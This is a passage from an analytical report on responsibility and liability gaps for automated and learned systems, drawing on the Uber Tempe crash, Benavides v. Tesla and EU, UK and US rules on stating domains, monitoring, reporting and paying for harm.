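Burton and colleagues trace gaps in responsibility to the specification. They describe a *semantic gap* between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to write down. It has three causes: the surroundings are too complex and changeable, the system is too complex, and people hand over decisions that used to depend on their own judgement. For example, a driver may cross a solid line to get round an obstacle, and other drivers expect this. An automated car that always obeys the line could cause a rear-end collision, but a manufacturer would struggle to write down every situation in which crossing it is acceptable.

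If the manufacturer can't specify the behaviour it wants, it can't ensure that the car behaves as intended or foresee what the car will do. This weakens its control and knowledge, which creates a responsibility gap even though the manufacturer helped to cause the harm.

It also contributes to a *liability gap*, in which victims bear their own losses. Under English law, when a bus driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the employer normally has to compensate her. Software is not a legal person and can't commit a legal wrong, so replacing the driver with software removes that claim against the company. The cyclist could still sue the company or the manufacturer for negligence, but she would have to prove fault, which is hard if nobody could foresee the software's behaviour. She could also bring a claim against the manufacturer for a defective product without proving fault, but she would have to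 show that the product was defective, and the manufacturer has a defence if the defect arose after it supplied the product. Burton and colleagues propose "tech neutrality", partly so that the law doesn't give companies a perverse incentive to choose machines over staff.

One medical example is AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for intensive care patients with sepsis. It uses 48 measurements to place a patient in one of 750 states, and ignores how the patient reached that state. A doctor might see that a patient already has too much fluid, but the electronic record doesn't capture every loss of fluid, so the system may recommend more. The doctor makes the final decision, which narrows the responsibility gap but doesn't close it, because busy doctors may come to rely on the recommendations without questioning them.

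Designers can narrow the semantic gap by restricting what a system does, such as keeping a car to certain roads in good weather. This moves part of the problem to the monitor, which has to detect when the car has left those conditions. Burton and colleagues also recommend *reflective equilibrium*, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. People with technical and practical knowledge judge what the system should do in difficult situations, many of them drawn from simulations. They compare those judgements with their wider moral and factual beliefs, and revise both until they fit together. This should help with dilemmas like the solid line. It helps less with dangers that the team doesn't think of and the simulations don't include, and Burton and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't settle who is responsible for what happens after the design stage.

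An incomplete specification leads to a moral gap less automatically than they suggest, because a manufacturer usually knows that its specification is incomplete and can take that into account when it decides where to sell the car. The liability gap depends even less on the specification. A legislature could close it by making companies pay regardless of fault, without anyone writing a better specification. The engineering problem remains, however, and *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) still describes gaps between the safety assurance of AI-based systems and that of conventional ones.

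### The Uber crash in Tempe

The opposite danger is that people will blame someone who had little control. Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human supervisor can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the company and its technology. Danaher cites her argument as a warning against rushing to fill every responsibility gap.

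A crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a good test of this. On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel and was supposed to be ready to take over. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

| Time before impact | Event |
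|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The classification keeps changing between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each change discards the record of her movement |
| 1.2 s | The system predicts a collision but waits one second before acting, a delay that Uber had added because of false alarms |
| 0.2 s | The system sounds an alert and begins to slow the car |
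| 0.02 s | Vasquez takes the wheel |

Uber had not designed the software to consider pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, so it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The crash resembles the missing sensor more than the ignored alarm. The alarm came too late to be useful, since it gave Vasquez 0.2 seconds to take over and drivers need about 2.7 on average. Uber could have made the car slow down whenever the software kept changing its label for an object ahead. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

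The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators, its lack of measures against automation complacency, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and the state's weak oversight of testing. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one a few months before the crash.

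Prosecutors divided the blame much less evenly. In March 2019, a county attorney said there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020, a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, suspended its tests for several months, and agreed to sell its self-driving unit in 2020.

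This partly supports Elish. Only the person nearest the crash faced criminal charges, although others had made the decisions that left her alone in the car with an almost useless alert. But Vasquez had a brake pedal, and her job was to watch the road, so she had more control than the crumple zone metaphor implies. Holding her responsible was reasonable, but prosecuting only her is much harder to justify. People further from a crash can also be blamed. Senior executives lost their jobs after the Cruise crash, in which the car had no operator.

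Companies can look for such mismatches before anyone is hurt. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) describes a responsibility gap as a mismatch between assigned responsibility and actual control, and proposes a method for finding these gaps in software that uses generative AI. Analysts compare how the system behaves with what each person is supposed to do, and write a requirement for human oversight wherever they find a gap. In a user study, experts rated the resulting requirements higher on average than those from a standard method on six of seven quality measures. Most participants were students, and nobody has yet validated the method on real industrial projects, but the comparison is easy to make. For Uber's test car, analysts would have compared the operator's duty to take over with an alert that came 0.2 seconds before impact.

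## What do laws and courts require of developers, deployers and users?

After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged only the person behind the wheel, but criminal law is a small part of what governs people who build and use learned systems. Most of the rules impose one of four duties: to state the system's domain, to watch for when the system leaves it or malfunctions, to report these events, and to pay for harm. These duties fall on different parties, and a gap in one can weaken the others, since a company that never watches its system will have little to report.

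### Stating the domain

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the developer, which it calls the provider, to supply instructions with any high-risk system. Under Article 13, these must give the system's intended purpose, the accuracy the developer measured, and any foreseeable circumstances that could lower that accuracy or create a risk. Such instructions come close to a written domain of use, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow them. Under Article 25, a deployer that repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. This could apply to a hospital that used a letter-summarising model to advise on drug doses.

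These duties don't apply yet. In 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing safety laws cover, such as many medical devices. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The invoice-paying agent would probably never count as high-risk. Cars and aircraft fall outside most of the Act because they have their own safety rules.

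In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for aircraft that separates two domains. As Torens and colleagues explain, the *operational domain* covers the whole aircraft, while the ODD covers the learned component. The drone in their flight tests could fly at up to 100 metres, but its person detector's ODD only went up to 50. An aircraft can therefore be well within its own limits while one of its components is outside its ODD. EASA's definition of an ODD includes the distribution of each condition as well as its range. The distribution would show, for example, if a system cleared for 20 to 50 metres had been trained almost entirely at 40. The guidance isn't binding, but EASA proposed formal specifications in November 2025.

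Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car's permission to drive itself depends on whether regulators find that it can do so safely and legally in its domain, the locations and circumstances in which it is meant to drive itself. California's rules for driverless cars go further and require the manufacturer to certify that the car can't drive itself outside its declared domain. The United States has no comparable rule for driver assistance, so a carmaker can write "highways only" in the manual and still let drivers switch the feature on anywhere.

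### Watching for exits and malfunctions

The AI Act divides responsibility for detecting failures between developer and deployer. Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that a person can understand its limits, notice anomalies and unexpected performance, and stop it safely. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system according to the instructions, and suspend it if it may pose a serious risk. Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers.

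In principle, this combines knowledge that developers and deployers usually hold separately. But the deployer monitors according to the developer's instructions, and if those don't mention older scanners, a hospital may not know to check them. Article 26 helps a little by requiring a deployer that controls the input data to make sure the data are relevant and representative for the system's purpose.

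Some transport rules require the machine to monitor its own operation. EU rules of 2022 for fully automated vehicles require the driving system to recognise the limits of its operational design domain (ODD). EASA's guidance calls for monitoring both the ODD and out-of-distribution inputs, partly because the older aviation software standard, DO-178, does not address how a learned component depends on its data. Such requirements ensure that a monitor exists, but it could still miss half of all exits from the ODD, so much depends on the test evidence that regulators accept.

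The UK Act ties the duty to a particular company. Every authorised car must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for keeping the car safe and legal when it drives itself. If the car needs a person to take over, it issues a *transition demand*. The Act requires that

- the person can perceive the demand,
- they have enough time to prepare and take control,
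- the car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime, and
- it deals safely with a person who doesn't respond.

Until that time runs out, the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for how the car drives. Afterwards they have a driver's ordinary responsibilities again. So if the car enters fog and issues no demand, the user normally stays immune and the regulator turns to the company. This is sensible, because the company chose the monitor and the user had no warning. But the immunity covers only cars that can drive without anyone watching the road, so someone using a system like Autopilot remains the driver. The government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

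US medical-device policy concentrates on the period before release. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future updates to a model, how the company will test them and what could go wrong. Once the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application. The plan covers changes to the model, but not changes in patients or scanners. Draft FDA guidance of January 2025 encourages plans for monitoring accuracy in use, but the agency doesn't routinely require them.

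### Reporting them

The main reporting duties have short deadlines.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developer | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| FDA rules | Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause them if repeated | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is necessary |
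| FDA rules | Hospital | Deaths and serious injuries | 10 working days |
| US crash-reporting order | Carmakers and operators of automated cars | Serious crashes with automation on in the last 30 seconds | 5 days |
| US vehicle-safety law | Carmaker | Safety defects | 5 working days after deciding that a defect exists |

(For medical devices in the EU, older rules with similar deadlines govern most reports. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty since August 2025 to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.)

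The 30-second rule prevents a company from leaving a crash out of its reports because the software switched itself off just before impact. NHTSA introduced the rule in a 2021 order, which it relaxed in 2025, replacing the one-day and ten-day reports that Cruise had to file. Cruise paid a $1.5 million civil penalty in 2024 for omissions in its reports and a further $500,000 criminal fine for a false report, both small sums for a subsidiary of General Motors.

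All these deadlines start when somebody learns or decides something, so an organisation that doesn't look for problems may never have to report them. Some rules limit the advantage of not looking. The FDA generally treats a manufacturer as aware once any employee is, so a company can't excuse itself by saying its managers didn't know. In a 1983 case against General Motors, a US court held that a carmaker can't avoid its duty to report a defect by declining to conclude that one exists. Article 72 of the AI Act should help most, because it makes monitoring itself a duty. The UK Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information from the regulator.

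A system's failure to flag sepsis is still likely to go unnoticed, because hospital staff may have no reason to connect a death from sepsis with an alert that never appeared.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

*Benavides v. Tesla* tested the legal consequences of stating a domain of use without enforcing it. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputed.

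On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot combined automatic steering with cruise control that kept a distance from the car ahead. According to the owner's manual, the steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use Autopilot on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with several curves and hardly any lighting, where people often walk.

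The car seems to have had the information it needed to keep automatic steering off. Tesla limited its cruise control to 45 miles an hour when the car wasn't on a highway or limited-access road, so the software must have had some way of telling these roads from others. Tesla used this only to limit the speed. An ordinary check on the type of road would have been enough to block the steering too, so most of the difficulties with detectors don't arise in this case.

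McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 miles an hour (100 km/h). A message on the display warned that the cruise control would not brake. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light, which an attentive driver could have seen from at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds away. The car's data showed that it detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but the car neither sounded a warning nor braked.

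Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before impact, about 46 metres from the Tahoe, and gave only a visual alert. The alert would have come too late for an average driver to react, and McGee was looking at the floor. The Tesla pushed the Tahoe into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died and he was seriously injured.

In the three months McGee had owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car disables Autopilot for the rest of a trip because the driver isn't paying attention. He often got Autopilot back by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again. On his last trip he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from a second. Tesla recorded all this but didn't significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

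### The arguments at trial

The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective because drivers could use it outside its ODD and because it did too little to keep them attentive. Autopilot checked for force on the steering wheel, and McGee had a hand on the wheel. One of the plaintiffs' experts said a camera facing the driver would have detected McGee's inattention faster. The plaintiffs also pointed out that General Motors already restricted its Super Cruise system to suitable roads.

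Tesla replied that industry guidance left it to the driver to decide when to use such systems. McGee had admitted that he knew it was his job to stop at the sign. Tesla's expert also tested three other 2019 cars, from Mercedes, Subaru and Volvo, to show that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. The judge excluded his daytime tests at 25 miles an hour because they were too unlike the crash, but allowed the night-time tests. None of the test cars had its driver-assistance features on, and the two sides disagreed about which of those features had still been working in McGee's car.

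Tesla's best argument, made in its motion after the trial (Tesla, 2025), is that blocking Autopilot on Card Sound Road wouldn't have stopped McGee from speeding or looking for his phone. The plaintiffs' experts had conceded that he might have done the same without Autopilot, and one said that nobody could know. But a driver who has to steer usually notices quickly when he looks away, which gives him a reason not to search the floor. McGee testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. The evidence that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot seems stronger than the evidence that doing so would have prevented this crash.

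The judge sent the design and warning claims to the jury but dismissed the claims that the car had a manufacturing defect and that Tesla had negligently misrepresented Autopilot. The plaintiffs suggested that mistakes in developing AI software might count as a manufacturing defect, but under Florida law a product has one only if it departs from its intended design, and there was no evidence that McGee's car did. A flaw that training puts into every car of the same model would therefore probably have to count as a design defect. The misrepresentation claim failed because the victims themselves had not relied on anything Tesla said.

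### The safety board's recommendation

The NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash, can't order a company to do anything. In 2017, after a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida the year before, it recommended that six carmakers add safeguards to restrict systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for (recommendation H-17-41). Tesla didn't respond, and the NTSB says NHTSA, which can order recalls, later rejected the idea. When Tesla recalled its cars in December 2023 to strengthen its checks on drivers, it still didn't limit Autopilot to suitable roads.

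The safety board's recommendation did not bind Tesla, but it helped a claim for punitive damages reach trial. Florida allows punitive damages against a carmaker only if it showed a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. The judge held before the trial that a reasonable jury could find such disregard, because the board had warned Tesla and there was evidence that Tesla could have fixed the problem. Tesla argued afterwards that the evidence at trial did not support punitive damages. It also cited *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court had refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash.

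### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla had to pay only its own share of the compensation, but all of the punitive damages.

| | Jury's full figure | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
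| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $243 million |

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, and Tesla had reportedly rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

The victims could recover damages from Tesla, which received only 33% of the blame, because they were bystanders. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that in most states, a driver who sued Tesla and received the larger share of the blame would collect nothing. It also infers from the verdict that the jury probably accepted the arguments about the ODD and driver monitoring. That inference is reasonable, but the jury heard several theories, and nobody can say how much of Tesla's 33% was for letting drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable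 roads.

Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict or cut the award. Florida normally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation, and Tesla argued that this meant three times its own share, or about $128 million. A cap based on the full compensation would be $387 million, which is too high to reduce the punitive damages. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Judge Beth Bloom refused Tesla's request in February 2026, saying the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

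Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The plaintiffs told the court that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Autopilot's defects led to the crash and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On November 9, 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Other courts don't have to follow a jury's verdict, but the appeals court's ruling could set a precedent, and dozens of similar cases are pending, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

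### Paying for harm in Europe

A court applying the EU's new Product Liability Directive would handle such a crash differently. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the car was defective, the manufacturer would have to pay the victim full compensation even if someone else, such as McGee, was also to blame. It could then try to recover some of the money from him. The directive doesn't provide for punitive damages.

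Several of its rules fit learned systems well.

- Software counts as a product, including a model that runs on the developer's own servers.
- A manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale if it came from a software update, or a missing safety update, within its control.
- When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider whether it can keep learning after the sale.
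- For a product whose very purpose is to prevent damage, courts must also consider any failure to do so. This could matter to a company that sells runtime monitors separately.

The directive makes manufacturers, importers and some others liable, but not a deployer that simply uses the product. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and lost data, but not purely financial loss, so the supplier that went bankrupt because an agent paid it late couldn't claim under it. A manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, so knowing less than its competitors doesn't help it. Member states can exclude this defence.

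Victims can get paid even more easily in the UK. Under an Act of 2018, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, who needn't prove a defect or anyone's fault. The insurer would pay a cyclist who was hit because no known detector could have handled their jacket, just as it would pay one who was hit because the car lacked a sensor. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but must show that the manufacturer is liable under the ordinary rules.

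### Which rule rewards building a detector?

Suppose a fleet causes €5 million of harm a year. A detector would cost €2 million a year and prevent €3 million of that harm, so it is worth having. Whether the company saves money by building it depends on who pays for the harm.

| Rule | Company's yearly cost without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-based, and victims can always prove fault | €5.0m | €2.0m |
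| Fault-based, and victims can prove fault 30% of the time | €1.5m | €2.0m |
| Strict liability, and victims can prove a defect 60% of the time | €3.0m | €3.2m |
| Strict liability, but the company pays a third because drivers share the blame | €1.7m | €2.7m |
| A statute makes the company pay for everything | €5.0m | €4.0m |

In the first two rows, a company that has fitted the detector isn't at fault and pays nothing for the remaining €2 million of harm. If proof is perfect, a company therefore gains more from fitting a well-known detector under a fault-based rule than under any other rule. But a fault-based rule gives nobody a reason to invent a better detector, and the gain disappears if victims can't prove what was missing. Under the other rules, the company gains from fitting the detector only if it has to pay for more than two thirds of the harm, because that is when it saves more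 than €2 million.

Making one entity pay for everything looks best on these figures, since it doesn't depend on proof and also gives that entity a reason to research dangers that nobody can yet detect. The UK gets only part of this benefit because the insurer pays first, and the developer's incentive depends on higher premiums, claims by insurers and the threat of losing its authorisation.

In *Benavides*, Tesla's share of the compensation was a third of the victims' losses, but punitive damages raised the total it had to pay to almost twice those losses. The extra amount could make up for harms that never lead to a successful claim, though one jury's figure is a crude way to do it.

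Tesla warns that such verdicts will lead manufacturers to abandon safety features. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) describes a brief in which business groups oppose any duty to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Tesla's warning is somewhat persuasive for emergency braking, because a company shouldn't be worse off for adding it, but much less so for restrictions on where drivers can use Autopilot, because the verdict gives companies a reason to add them.

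Fault-based rules and punitive damages can also give companies a reason not to look for failures. The plaintiffs used Tesla's own record of McGee's strikeouts to show what the company knew. If Tesla had never counted them, that evidence wouldn't have existed. Likewise, if a company tests its monitor and records that it misses one case in ten, a lawyer can show that record to a jury. Courts can reduce this effect by asking what a careful company would have known. Under strict liability, the company pays for a defect whether or not it knew about it, so it gains less from ignorance and has more reason to find the defect first.

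### What the logs can prove

Without the car's data, the jury would have had little more than McGee's admission that he was looking for his phone. The data showed when Autopilot shut off and that the car had detected the obstacles. They also helped Tesla by showing that McGee was pressing the accelerator. The two sides disputed how Tesla had handled the data after the crash. Tesla points out that the judge found no bad faith, but she still let the jury hear about Tesla's handling of the data.

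NHTSA is asking for the same kind of evidence in its investigation of how Tesla's cars cope with poor visibility. For each crash, it wants the software version, the number and type of visibility alerts, the time from the last alert to the crash, and the available video and vehicle logs. This evidence would help show whether the monitor failed to detect the glare, warned too late, or gave a timely alert that the driver ignored.

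The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Developers and deployers must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months may be too short, because the Product Liability Directive lets victims sue for up to three years after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable. A hospital that kept its logs for only six months could lawfully delete the record of a missed diagnosis before the patient knew about it.

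Under the directive, missing evidence can count against the manufacturer. Once a victim has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the manufacturer has to prove otherwise. The same presumption can apply when a product lacks logging that the law requires. These rules are probably the best answer to companies that would rather not check their products for failures, because having no records no longer helps them in court.

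A complete log can still miss the failure. If a monitor doesn't recognise fog, its log will show normal visibility until the crash. Investigators can discover the error only from data the monitor didn't produce, such as the original video or readings from a separate sensor. Keeping all this data from every trip would be expensive and intrusive, but a car could save the last 30 seconds whenever it crashes or brakes hard, or when the driver takes over. A short random sample from uneventful trips would also help, since some of the monitor's errors don't lead to a crash.
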